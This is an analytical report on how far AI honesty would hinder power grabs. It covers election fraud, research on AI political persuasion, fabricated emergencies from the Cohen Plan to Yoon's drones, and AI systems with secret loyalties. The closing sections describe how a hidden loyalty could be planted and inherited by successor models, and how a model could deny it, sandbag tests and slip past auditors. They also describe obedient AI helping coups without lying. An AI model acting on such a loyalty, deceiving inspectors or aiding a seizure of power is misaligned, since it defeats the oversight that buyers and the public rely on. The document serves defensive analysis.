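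A result like this can still help a ruler by giving officials a formal reason to comply. Even without believing the count, a judge can say that the electoral council has ruled, a police officer that he is protecting a lawful government, and a civil servant that certification is not her responsibility. The political scientist Alberto Simpser argued in *Why Governments and Parties Manipulate Elections* (2013) that blatant fraud can even strengthen a ruler, because it shows everyone how much he can get away with.

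The full-knowledge test gives an unusually clear answer for the Venezuelan public because the opposition more or less ran it. The opposition published the tally sheets, the whole country discussed them, and the plan still worked. The sheets made González's victory common knowledge, but they didn't show a colonel whether his counterparts in other garrisons would refuse to fire on a crowd. Each colonel needed to know that they would before refusing himself.

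An honest AI would therefore obstruct the first kind of fraud much more than the second. If an election commission relied on an AI system to add up the votes, the system would refuse to report a false total, and a close false result might not stand if the system answered every judge and journalist truthfully. An AI could also check thousands of scanned tally sheets against one another in minutes, which would help when officials dismiss genuine documents as forgeries, as Maduro's officials did. But Maduro's opponents had already convinced most people that their tally sheets were genuine.

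When a fraudulent election only has to provide a formal basis for holding power, an honest but obedient AI can help without saying anything false. It can truthfully write that the electoral council has declared Maduro the winner and that the supreme court has confirmed this. It can also draft the inauguration schedule and process the dismissals of officials who objected. It would be lying only if it added that he had received the most votes, which none of these tasks requires.

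### Winning votes by persuasion

A candidate who wins by persuading voters has normally done nothing wrong. Persuasion matters to power grabs because many autocrats first came to office through elections, and because a few companies control the most persuasive AI systems. How much an honest AI could contribute depends on how much of that persuasive power comes from false claims.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments on this, in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model arguing for a set position, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The experiments covered 707 issues,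 and a model whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers rated the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims.

Across conditions, a conversation with a model moved people's opinions 9.4 points on average. The most effective of eight strategies was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, which moved opinion 10.6 points. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinion 8.3 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people worry about most, added less than half a point.

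Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to argue from information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points. In those conditions, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

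This doesn't show that falsehoods persuade better than truths. A model that makes 22 claims in a conversation instead of six may run out of good ones. The researchers tested whether falsehoods are more persuasive by telling one model to use fabricated information. It became slightly less persuasive, by a margin that chance could explain. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test is weak evidence about what more determined lying could do.

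Hause Lin and colleagues studied candidates rather than issues in experiments that *Nature* published at the same time. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump and was instructed to stick to facts. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025), reports that support moved by 2 to 3 points out of 100 and puts the effect of ordinary political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. About a third of the shift remained a month later. Effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where roughly one participant in ten switched their stated vote, according to The Star's *Studies: AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025).

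Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence: Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) reports that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so this kind of persuasion does not depend on hiding its purpose. Knowing the purpose may still weaken the effect. Orchinik and Rand's *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short general warning made people less susceptible.

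The models also made false claims despite their instructions, and those arguing for right-leaning candidates did so more often. Many of these claims were probably errors rather than lies, but an honest AI can still mislead voters by mistake.

A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare, but AI still moved people 4.6 points further. AI's advantage vanished when the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human typing speed, which suggests that the advantage came from the volume of information.

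Across conditions in the same study, the total number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of mind. Listeners could barely tell the two apart, as the share of false claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

### What honesty would leave

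By a rough estimate, an AI that made only true claims would keep nearly nine tenths of its persuasive effect. The most persuasive conditions in the 2025 experiments averaged 22.1 claims per conversation, about 6.6 of them inaccurate, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. On that basis, removing the inaccurate claims would reduce the effect by about 2 points out of 15.9. The loss might be even smaller if the AI replaced them with true ones.

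The estimate relies on a correlation and treats all claims as interchangeable. A forged recording of a candidate taking a bribe could sway more voters than twenty accurate statistics about housing. Honesty should also reduce persuasiveness more when the facts are against the speaker. On most policy questions both sides have plenty of true things to say, but a president with a dismal record on jobs would have few favorable facts to cite on that subject.

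Much also depends on which standard of honesty the AI follows. An AI that only avoids lying can still list all of a government's successes and omit its failures. AIhub quotes David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 papers, as saying that arguments made of accurate claims "can still mislead by omission." Tarsney's stricter standard, which considers what fully informed people would believe, would permit only persuasion that still works after people hear the other side.

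Nobody has measured how much that is. An experiment could do so by having each participant also talk to an equally capable AI arguing the opposite side, then measuring how much of the first AI's effect remained. Some persuasion would certainly survive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, told ChatGPT to argue for the consensus among economists without fabricating evidence or deceiving anyone. It still corrected people's misconceptions, though less well when they had read that it favoured the other party.

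### From experiments to elections

The experiments ensure that voters sit through the conversation, which a campaign can't do. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion without that guarantee. The researchers built their own chatbot and gave 3,160 registered voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some participants' views on a universal basic income, but only when the subject came up naturally. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation, given to another group at the end, moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the effects were about 1 and 21 percentage points respectively, and the smaller one was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

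The covert method was rarely used and had little effect when it was. The chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its targets never saw it mentioned. Even among those who saw its arguments, opinion moved by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. The third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings had more than twice as many conversations containing persuasion as the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Brevity may explain the weak effect, since the passages on basic income had a median length of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation, so the experiment doesn't show that candour itself is persuasive. It suggests that a company secretly instructing its chatbot to favour a candidate would gain little unless it pushed harder. Even with this gentle version, users rated the chatbot as more biased and became less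 willing to keep using it.

Velez and colleagues caution that they studied an obscure subject and did not try training a model to persuade, which a company could do. Voters may also start to discuss politics with chatbots more often. In late September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting.

Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If a campaign got, optimistically, a fifth of the electorate into such a conversation, average opinion would have moved by about 0.4 points half a year later. A conversation in the final week before the vote would have a larger effect, and a tight race can be decided by less than a point. But these points measure agreement with a policy, which may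 not translate into votes.

Participants in these studies also heard from only one persuader. In a real campaign, the other party would have its own AI, and their effects might largely cancel out, but not if one side had exclusive access to the best system. The system's supplier could create the same imbalance by letting it argue for one candidate and refuse to argue for the other. The system could do this without lying, and could disclose the policy to anyone who asked.

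## Fabricated grounds for emergency rule

Most constitutions let a government set aside some of the usual limits on its power during war, rebellion or a similar emergency. An elected leader who wants to escape those limits therefore has a reason to invent, exaggerate or provoke an emergency.

Such a pretext can do up to three jobs, and different people have to accept it for each.

| What the pretext does | Who has to accept it | For how long | What can take its place |
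|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers a legal power | Whoever must approve the emergency, such as a legislature, a cabinet or a head of state | Until they vote or sign, and again if a court reviews the decision | A friendly majority, or open disregard for the law |
| Gives officials a reason to obey | Officers, police and civil servants | Until they have carried out their orders | Discipline, fear or pay |
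| Delays opposition | Rival politicians, the press and the public | Until the government controls the streets and the broadcasters | Arrests, censorship or real popularity |

People can accept a pretext without believing it. A general who suspects that a captured document is fake can still make the arrests, and if he stands trial he can say that he trusted it. Delaying opposition depends more on real belief, because nobody can order a rival politician to wait. But she only has to hesitate until she is arrested, so a story that would be disproved within a month can still be good enough.

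### The Cohen Plan

Getúlio Vargas had governed Brazil since 1930, and an election due in January 1938 would have replaced him. According to Brewminate's *The Cohen Plan*, a popular history, Congress had grown tired of extending the emergency powers it had granted after a failed communist revolt in 1935, and was resisting new ones.

According to the encyclopedia entry *Cohen Plan*, Captain Olympio Mourão Filho, head of propaganda for the far-right Integralist party, wrote a detailed plan for a communist takeover of Brazil. The plan reached General Góes Monteiro, the army's chief of staff and a confidant of Vargas. On September 29, 1937, war minister Eurico Dutra went on national radio to ask for renewed emergency powers. Congress changed its mind and approved them overwhelmingly, and most of the press and public believed the plan was genuine.

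On November 10 Vargas closed Congress, cancelled the election and imposed a new constitution. Congress had to believe the forgery only until it voted, and the public only for about six weeks. Góes Monteiro publicly called it a fake in 1945, when the regime was already collapsing.

Congress might well have refused the emergency powers if it had known the truth, so deception was probably essential to getting them lawfully. It is less clear that the coup needed deception. Levine writes in *Father of the poor* that Vargas secured the support of the military command, and the troops who closed Congress in November could perhaps have done so in September. Nobody knows how many lower-ranking officers obeyed because they believed the plot was real.

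### The attack on Enrile's car

On the evening of September 22, 1972, someone riddled the car of the Philippine defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, with bullets in a Manila suburb. Enrile was travelling in another car and was unhurt. President Ferdinand Marcos announced martial law the next day and cited the attack as one of his reasons.

Enrile told several versions of the story. The Philippine Daily Inquirer's 2012 fact-check, *True or false*, compares them. In December 1985, while still Marcos's minister, he insisted to the journalist Raymond Bonner that the attack was real. Two months later, leading a revolt against Marcos, he told a press conference that it had been staged. In his 2012 memoir, he again said it was real and blamed his political opponents for spreading the story, after the 1986 revolution, that it was fake. Later that year, as the Philippine news site Rappler reports,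 he told an interviewer, "I said the ambush was staged, but I did not say who staged it."

Enrile had something to gain each time, so his word is weak evidence either way. Other evidence suggests the ambush was staged. Oscar Lopez, who lived nearby, said his driver had watched a car stop beside an electricity post and some people shoot at it. His account is second-hand, and his family opposed Marcos. But *Ambush of Enrile* (2024), a summary from the University of the Philippines Diliman, dates the exposure to 1976 and says Marcos had told Enrile to "Make it look good." If that date is right, the story is ten years older than the revolution that Enrile's memoir links it to.

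Enrile's best argument is that he had no motive to fake the attack, because martial law was already "an irreversible fact", as he wrote. The proclamation is dated September 21, so it can't have relied on an attack the following evening, and the constitution let the president declare martial law without asking anyone. But this only shows that Marcos didn't need the attack to invoke that power. Rappler cites the political scientist David Wurfel, who wrote that Marcos signed the decree on September 20 but felt he needed one more incident to justify carrying it out. After the shooting, Marcos wrote in his diary that it "makes the martial law proclamation a necessity", which is odd because he had already signed the decree.

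Marcos hardly needed the attack even as a justification. Lopez telephoned his family's newspaper, which sent a reporter, but within hours soldiers were closing newspapers and arresting opposition politicians. Marcos would probably still have succeeded if every Filipino had known the truth that night. If the attack was staged, staging it required almost nothing of him and made martial law a little easier to defend.

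### South Korea's drones

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television late on December 3, 2024. Soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly, but enough lawmakers got inside to vote the declaration down, and martial law ended after about six hours.

Two courts have found that Yoon tried to create an emergency beforehand. In October 2024, North Korea accused the South of flying drones over Pyongyang to drop leaflets. Newsday's *Ousted South Korean President Yoon given prison term for drone flights* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to 30 years in prison for aiding an adversary and abusing his power, finding that he had sought to provoke an armed attack by the North. On December 4, 2026, the Seoul High Court reduced the sentence to 23 years but still found that he had approved the flights to create conditions for martial law, according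 to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026).

The judges reduced Yoon's sentence because they acquitted him on some counts, according to Zhang and Sun (2026), reporting for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. They upheld his conviction for benefiting the enemy. The Korea Times reports that they read that offence more narrowly than the trial court had, requiring actual damage to the country's military interests, but concluded that the flights had caused it. Yoon's lawyers say the drones were a response to the thousands of trash-carrying balloons the North had sent south. They also deny that he ordered the flights or approved them afterwards, according to Hong and Lee (2026), reporting for the Korean news agency Newsis.

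Provoking an emergency differs from faking one. If the North had attacked, the president could have described a real attack and real damage on television. The public would have been wrong only about why the attack happened, and almost everything the government needed to say about it could have been true.

But no attack came, and Yoon relied on the grievances he already had. In his address he accused liberal lawmakers of being "anti-state" forces and complained about the impeachment of senior officials and cuts to his budget. He later added suspicions of election fraud. When the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, it accepted many of the underlying facts, including 22 impeachment motions since he took office. *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, an English translation of the verdict, shows that the judges considered all his reasons together and still found no crisis that could justify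 martial law.

Yoon also mishandled the legal procedure for declaring martial law, which required the Cabinet to deliberate. Kim Tong-Hyung's *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports on a separate seven-year sentence that became final in July 2026. Yoon called 11 Cabinet members to his office, and several testified that he simply told them his decision. The courts found that he later falsified the official proclamation to hide the lapse, then destroyed it. However, The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon acquitted of perjury in appellate trial* (2026) reports that the High Court, which acquitted him of perjury in September, thought he had probably tried to meet the minimum requirements. Together with the ministers' testimony, this suggests that he wanted them present but didn't much care what they believed.

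The Constitutional Court said the Assembly was able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police were "passive". A deadly clash at the border might have made soldiers more willing to follow orders and citizens less willing to resist, though nobody can know. Yoon received a life sentence in February 2026 for leading an insurrection. Both he and the prosecutors, who wanted the death penalty, have appealed.

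### Real crises and popular grievances

Alberto Fujimori did not need a fabricated emergency to rule by decree in Peru. In April 1992, with tanks in the streets, he dissolved Congress and suspended the constitution, then ruled by decree until an elected assembly met to write a new one. Cameron's *Self-Coups* records his claim that he was making democracy more direct, authentic and efficient. Whether or not he meant it, he did not have to deceive anyone about what he was doing.

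Peru had real problems, including the Shining Path insurgency and a wrecked economy, and most people disliked Congress. *Peruvians campaign to overthrow Dictator Alberto Fujimori*, from the Global Nonviolent Action Database, puts Fujimori's support after the coup at 80%. People may not have answered pollsters frankly with tanks in the streets, but he also won re-election in 1995 with 64% of the vote, according to *Reengineering Peru* (2019). Like a pretext, his popularity gave officials a reason to go along and left the opposition with few followers. But it could not give him the legal power to dissolve Congress in this way, so he acted without it.

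Yoon had grievances too, but a leader can rely on a grievance instead of inventing an emergency only if enough people share it. Voters had given the opposition a large majority only eight months before he declared martial law.

The Reichstag fire was a real event that Adolf Hitler's government used to justify emergency rule. On February 27, 1933, four weeks after Hitler became chancellor, fire destroyed the main chamber of the German parliament. The government blamed the communists, and the next day President Hindenburg signed a decree suspending basic rights. Police arrested thousands of communists, and on March 23 parliament voted to let Hitler make laws without it.

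Police had caught a young Dutch stonemason, Marinus van der Lubbe, in the building. Hett (2015), in *This Story Is about Something Fundamental*, acknowledges a consensus among historians since the 1960s that he acted alone, but disputes it. Hett argues that former Nazis developed the lone-culprit account. In one example, from History News Network's *Are Historians Too Credulous of the Single Culprit Explanation*, he writes that Fritz Tobias, whose 1962 book did most to establish the account, relied on a chemist's finding of no petrol in a carpet from a different room. Tobias never published a letter he had in which the same chemist recalled concluding in 1933 that somebody had used a liquid accelerant to prepare the fire.

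The historian Richard Evans, whom Hett quotes, calls the case for a lone culprit "overwhelming". Moorhouse, in *The Reichstag Fire*, also believes there was a lone culprit and thinks a recent book has arguably settled the matter. Hett's letter damages Tobias's credibility more than it incriminates the Nazis, because an accelerant would be evidence of accomplices but would not show who they were.

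On either account, the communist uprising that the decree was supposed to prevent was imaginary. If van der Lubbe acted alone, Hitler depended on a fire that someone else had set and a false story about who was behind it. Some historians who hold this view think the Nazi leaders believed the story that night, in which case the pretext was false but at first nobody was lying. That December, a German court acquitted the four communists on trial, but the acquittal changed nothing because Hitler had already banned every other party.

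### Forging, blaming and drafting

Writing a Cohen Plan is much like writing the president's fake memo about an armed revolt. Of the three standards of honesty, only a refusal to help the principal deceive others reliably rules it out, and only if the AI recognises the document's purpose. Mourão later said he wrote the plan as an internal exercise, imagining how a communist revolt might unfold. Armies often commission such exercises, so an AI might not suspect a request for one. It could mark every page as fiction, but someone could retype the document without the label.

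It is harder to get an honest AI to blame the wrong people for an attack. If the AI knows that the government staged the attack, it cannot tell parliament that rebels did it, whichever standard of honesty it follows. Under the narrowest standard, it could still say, truthfully, that the rebels threatened the minister last month, and let parliament draw the wrong conclusion. The wider standards forbid that too.

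All three standards allow silence. South Korea's defence minister first issued a vague denial of the drone flights, and his ministry then said it could neither confirm nor deny them. An honest but obedient AI could not have issued the denial if it knew about the flights, but it could have given every reporter the ministry's later answer. If the provocation had worked, that answer alone might have kept the cause of the resulting attack uncertain for the few days that mattered.

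Drafting the decree is even easier. An AI could have accurately listed the impeachments and budget cuts that Yoon cited. It should have said no if asked whether they met the legal conditions for martial law, but a president can request a draft without asking that question. If he falsely tells the AI that an attack has occurred, the draft may look both truthful and lawful.

### When the AI has been deceived

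Suppose a president gives an AI system a forged intelligence report, photographs of a burnt-out car and a false confession, and asks for a decree and a speech to parliament. The AI believes the evidence, writes that rebels have attacked the government, and later repeats this to any legislator who asks. It isn't lying, because it believes what it says, and it isn't knowingly helping anyone deceive, so even the widest standard of honesty doesn't stop it. Tarsney's standard would count the statement as misleading, since well-informed people would reject it, but the AI lacks the information to apply that test.

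A rule requiring AI systems to follow the law has the same weakness. Forethought recommends that developers adopt such a rule, and it would stop many illegal orders. But whether an emergency decree is lawful depends on whether there is an emergency, and here the AI has only the president's word for that. If the president deceives the AI as well as the other participants, the plan can go ahead.

How easily this works depends on where the AI gets its information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in five presidents who report an emergency is making it up. Real emergencies produce a convincing file 95% of the time, and fake ones produce one 90% of the time, because forgers are careful. The probability that the emergency is real, given a convincing file, is then

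(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.90) ≈ 0.81

The file raises the probability that the emergency is real by only one percentage point, however detailed it is. Suppose the AI can also consult a source that the president doesn't control, and that source confirms 90% of real emergencies and 10% of fake ones. Confirmation raises the probability to about 97%, and a failure to confirm lowers it to about 32%. An AI that asks for an independent check is therefore much harder for the president to misuse than one that asks for more documents.

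The one-in-five figure should vary with the country and the request. *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* (Won, 2025) notes that the court cited abuses of emergency powers by earlier South Korean leaders in 1952, 1971, 1972, 1979 and 1980. An AI given this history should be more suspicious of a president who wants to close parliament than of one who wants to evacuate a flooded valley. But suspicion can also do harm, because some attacks are real and a government may have to respond before anyone can verify them.

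A president can also cut off the independent sources. Marcos closed the newspapers, and the Brazilian army both supplied the Cohen Plan and vouched for it. An AI system used throughout a government might be better placed to detect a false pretext, since the copy that schedules drone flights has access to information that the copy drafting the decree lacks. But secrecy rules would normally prevent the copies from sharing that information, often for good reasons, and an obedient copy would not disclose it.

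An AI system's reputation for honesty makes it more useful to a president who deceives it, because people may trust its account of an attack more than his. The AI can limit this by saying where its information comes from. "The general staff reports a communist plot, and I have seen no other evidence" is true even if the plot is invented. Such a statement would not have stopped a Brazilian Congress that trusted the general staff, but any member who had doubts would have known whom to question.

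## AI systems with hidden loyalties and secret military preparation

A president who invents an emergency may have to convince a legislature, an officer corps and the public that it is real. Someone who secretly controls machines that can fight has far fewer people to fool, mainly the engineers who inspect AI systems, the officials who buy them and the commanders who rely on them. A person could gain this control by building a hidden loyalty into systems that an army adopts, by building weapons in secret, or by hacking the army's own systems. All three plans depend on some people not knowing about them, but it is less clear that they require anyone to lie.

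### What counts as a secret loyalty

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, defines a model as secretly loyal if it advances a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to its operators, auditors or users. The paper calls that actor the principal, but "hidden principal" is clearer here because the system also has an official principal, such as a defence ministry, whose instructions it appears to follow. The hidden principal could be a hostile state or an executive at the company that made the model.

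Their online summary, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty on purpose. This condition may exclude the best-known real case, which involved Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, users found that the model looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this, and that the behaviour came from the model's knowledge of who had made it.

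*How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* compares planted loyalties with hidden goals that arise by accident. It argues that accidental loyalties are less worrying because no power-seeking executive is waiting to use them. But if they turn out to be common, deliberate loyalties become easier to deny, since a culprit can claim that the model's loyalty was accidental.

Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two dimensions. Breadth of activation is how often the loyalty affects the system's behavior, from responding only to a single narrow trigger to constantly searching for opportunities. Breadth of action is how much the system decides for itself, from giving one fixed response to choosing whatever would most help the hidden principal.

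### Four steps from the laboratory to a coup

| Step | What happens | Who has to be in the dark | Is a false belief indispensable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Someone trains the loyalty into a model | Colleagues and security staff at the developer | No, if nobody is checking |
| Inheritance | The model helps to build its successors and passes the loyalty on | Whoever reviews the training and tests the new models | Usually, because each new model gets tested |
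| Adoption | An army or government deploys the system | Auditors, buyers and commanders | Yes |
| Action | The system acts for its hidden principal | Anyone who could still stop it | Only until stopping it is impossible |

In 2025, Forethought believed it would be very difficult to introduce a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing, because the work would take many skilled people. If AI research were automated, an executive could give the job to AI systems, and there might be few human colleagues left to notice.

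The loyalty then has to pass to later models, because the model it started in will probably be obsolete before any army hands its weapons over to AI. In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Joe Kwon considers this the attacker's most predictable weakness. A loyal model can favour its hidden principal in many small ways, but it can pass on its loyalty only through the process that produces its successors, which defenders can watch closely.

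Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors have a 20% chance of catching the loyalty each time it passes to a new generation. If the inspections are independent, the loyalty has a 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% chance of escaping detection for five generations. If the inspections all share the same blind spot, a loyalty that gets past the first one gets past them all, so its chance of escaping stays at 80%. That chance could be even higher if the inspectors rely on AI systems that already share the loyalty.

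Deception matters most when a military adopts the system. A head of state may be able to demand forces that are openly loyal to him, but a company executive has no such claim, and no defence ministry would knowingly buy an army that answers to its supplier. The military must hold a false belief about the machines' loyalty, not just lack information, because a commander who deploys an armed machine believes something about whom it obeys. A contract or safety certificate probably confirms that belief, so there is likely to be a false written statement, although the person who signed it may have believed it.

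Armies have begun to adopt AI widely, but not yet in the form this pathway needs. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that the Pentagon opened ChatGPT and Grok to those workers. Its AI platform had more than 2 million users in one week of September, according to Graham (2026) in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Commercial models also run on classified networks that support real operations. But Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* one official's complaint that he couldn't even use the platform inside his inbox. A secretly loyal office assistant could slant advice and leak plans, but it could not carry out the physical part of a coup, such as surrounding a parliament.

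### Asking the system whom it serves

If an inspector asks a military AI system whether it would ever put anyone's wishes ahead of lawful orders, and the system knows that it would, a truthful answer reveals its secret loyalty and ends the plan. The loyalty can stay secret without a lie only if the system declines to answer, does not know about the loyalty, or is never asked.

A military AI system can refuse to answer questions about its loyalties more easily than most other systems can, because it has many legitimate secrets. A sergeant who gets no answer therefore learns very little. A buyer is better placed because he can make an answer a condition of the sale.

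Buyers may also not think to test for hidden loyalties. They test whether a system identifies targets correctly and keeps working when the enemy jams its radio. Testing whether it would obey the supplier's chief executive over the general staff is unusual, but adding that test takes almost no extra effort.

Whether the system knows about its own loyalty probably depends on the two dimensions. Kwon argues that a broadly loyal model must in some form represent who its principal is, what that principal wants, and whether acting now is too risky. A narrow loyalty may be closer to an automatic response.

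| | Fixed action | System chooses its own actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow trigger** | One trained habit, which the system may know nothing about | Normal work until a signal arrives, then whatever helps the hidden principal; the system may know little beforehand |
| **Constantly active** | A constant search for chances to do one thing, which the system might notice in itself | Every task weighed for opportunities; the system probably knows whom it serves |

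These guesses about self-knowledge are rough, because a model can use information it cannot report. If they are right, honesty protects best against the loyalty in the bottom right corner. The loyalty in the top right corner is more troubling, because a system that has it might sincerely say it serves the ministry and could still carry out a coup when its hidden principal gave the signal.

Forethought warns that a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate it. An honesty standard that prohibits misleading people would forbid this, but one that prohibits only false statements would not, since a wrong move in a simulated battle is not a statement.

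### When the system has learned to lie

A secretly loyal AI is built to be dishonest, so its answers about its loyalties are unreliable. Anyone who can train a hidden loyalty into a model can also try to train the model to deny it. Researchers have already built small demonstrations that are hard to detect, and their summary reports that direct questioning never exposed the loyalty. A developer's goal of making its models honest therefore helps only if training achieves it and someone can verify that it did, because a buyer otherwise can't tell an honest denial from a trained one.

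The objection is right about the finished weapon, but it applies less to the systems that build it. Honesty training is most useful before the secret loyalty exists, because the first AI researchers an executive orders to plant it are not yet disloyal to the company and may be honest. Under the widest standard, they should refuse, because the order asks them to help deceive whoever buys the product. Honest but obedient researchers would do the work and keep quiet about it, but they could not lie to an auditor who asked whether anyone had given them such an order.

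An executive can get around this by using a version of the model without safeguards, so Forethought wants developers to restrict even their most senior staff's access to such versions. The executive can also present the order as safety research. Kwon and colleagues want researchers to build loyal models to study them, so such a request might not look suspicious. Forethought suggests requiring several people to approve this work and later checking the logs against each person's official duties.

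Auditors don't have to rely on a finished model's answers if they can see how the developer made it. The essay on schemer motivations cites an exercise in which auditors identified a model's hidden goal after finding the training data that had planted it. Forethought recommends giving auditors the training data, the model's internals and ideally the code and its history. It also recommends storing a digital fingerprint of each model in several places, so that anyone can check whether somebody has since altered the model.

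Auditors also know roughly what to look for, because a secretly loyal AI must be loyal to someone. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates there are about 25 high-priority candidates, such as heads of AI companies and senior officials of powerful states, or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes everyone with access to the training systems. An auditor can test for loyalty to each candidate in turn. Kwon cautions that each test takes substantial resources, since it has to distinguish real favouritism from chance.

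False alarms would add to the auditor's work. If each test wrongly flagged a model with no hidden loyalty 2% of the time, independent tests of 25 names would produce at least one false alarm in about 40% of such models (1 − 0.98²⁵). Testing 2,000 names would produce an average of 40 false alarms per model. So a positive result could justify a closer look but not an accusation, especially if training sometimes biases models toward their makers by accident.

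### Several suppliers

A buyer can also have one company's model check another's. This works better against secret loyalties than against many other faults, because a conspirator who has infiltrated one company has probably not infiltrated its rivals. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* makes this argument but also says it is more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead of the others, leaving nobody able to check its work. Forethought adds that buying weapons from several manufacturers achieves little if they all designed them with the same company's AI.

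The Pentagon has moved towards using several suppliers, for other reasons. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters in September 2026 that relying on a single model had been a mistake because that model might have fallen behind its competitors. By then, Vincent reports, the department had moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic's models to other companies' models after a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic had wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on terms that allowed "all lawful purposes".

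In that dispute, the government told a court that Anthropic might disable its technology or alter the model's behaviour during a war if the company felt that its "red lines" were being crossed, according to eNCA's *US govt says Anthropic AI an 'unacceptable risk' to military*. Anthropic had stated its limits publicly, so this is not an allegation of secret loyalty. The company replied that it has no "kill switch", that the Pentagon can test its models before deploying them, and that the company cannot see or control them afterwards, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026).

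The absence of a kill switch addresses the government's concern about remote interference. It wouldn't rule out a secret loyalty in any company's model, because the loyalty would already be in the model when it was delivered. Testing before deployment could rule one out if the tests were good enough.

### Building weapons in secret

Someone who can't subvert the army's machines might build their own. Forethought describes a head of state or senior officer who abuses military procurement to assemble a personal guard. It also describes a company that automates its own workforce, builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots, and switches to making weapons when the government tries to break it up.

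Either plan has to stay secret only until the private army is too strong for the state to shut down. Fast automated research and production would shorten that period.

In the past, a project like this needed thousands of workers, any of whom might have exposed it. Suppose each person has a 0.1% chance per year of doing so (another invented figure). A project with 5,000 workers then has less than a 1% chance of staying secret for a year, while one with 20 people and a robot workforce has a 98% chance.

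Forethought slightly overstates the case when it says that the number of people needed makes secrecy virtually impossible today. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. In June 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation into war spending, asked Secretary of War Henry Stimson about an enormous plant in Washington State. Stimson told him it was part of a secret project, and Truman let the matter drop. The project was lawful, and Soviet spies had penetrated it despite the secrecy, but the exchange shows that concealment can require little lying when the person asking respects official secrecy. A head of state who built a personal guard could rely on the same respect.

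Automation removes workers who might reveal what a factory is making, but some outsiders may still ask about it, because factories need land, electricity and raw materials and show up on satellite images. A company can refuse to answer a journalist, but it can't so easily refuse an inspector who has the power to close the site. When an inspector asks, the company probably needs to lie or give a misleading cover story.

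An honest but obedient AI could do nearly everything else, including designing the weapons, running the factories and ordering the parts, without making a false statement to anyone. The owner could tell the few necessary lies himself, perhaps in a licence application and an interview with a regulator. An automated conspiracy may therefore need only one human liar, whereas one with thousands of human workers needs many of them to maintain the cover story. The AI's honesty becomes an obstacle mainly if inspectors have the right to question it directly.

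In the company's version of the plan, even asking directly what the robots are for may not help. If the owner has not yet decided to seize power, "these are general-purpose robots" is a true and complete answer. Forethought therefore recommends that governments supervise factories according to what they could quickly be converted to make, which an honest AI can report whatever its owner intends. Forethought also proposes "AI whistleblowing", in which AI systems alert independent bodies when someone asks for help with a coup. This would cover cases where an honest AI might otherwise stay silent, but it requires more than honesty, because the AI would have to volunteer what it knows.

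### Hacking military AI

In another of Forethought's scenarios, a president and a few senior officials have sole access to the most advanced hacking tools. When the legislature opposes him, the president takes over many of the army's automated systems at once, disables some, and uses the rest to impose martial law. Unlike the plotters who hacked the military's AI adviser, he does not need to persuade officers, because he controls the weapons.

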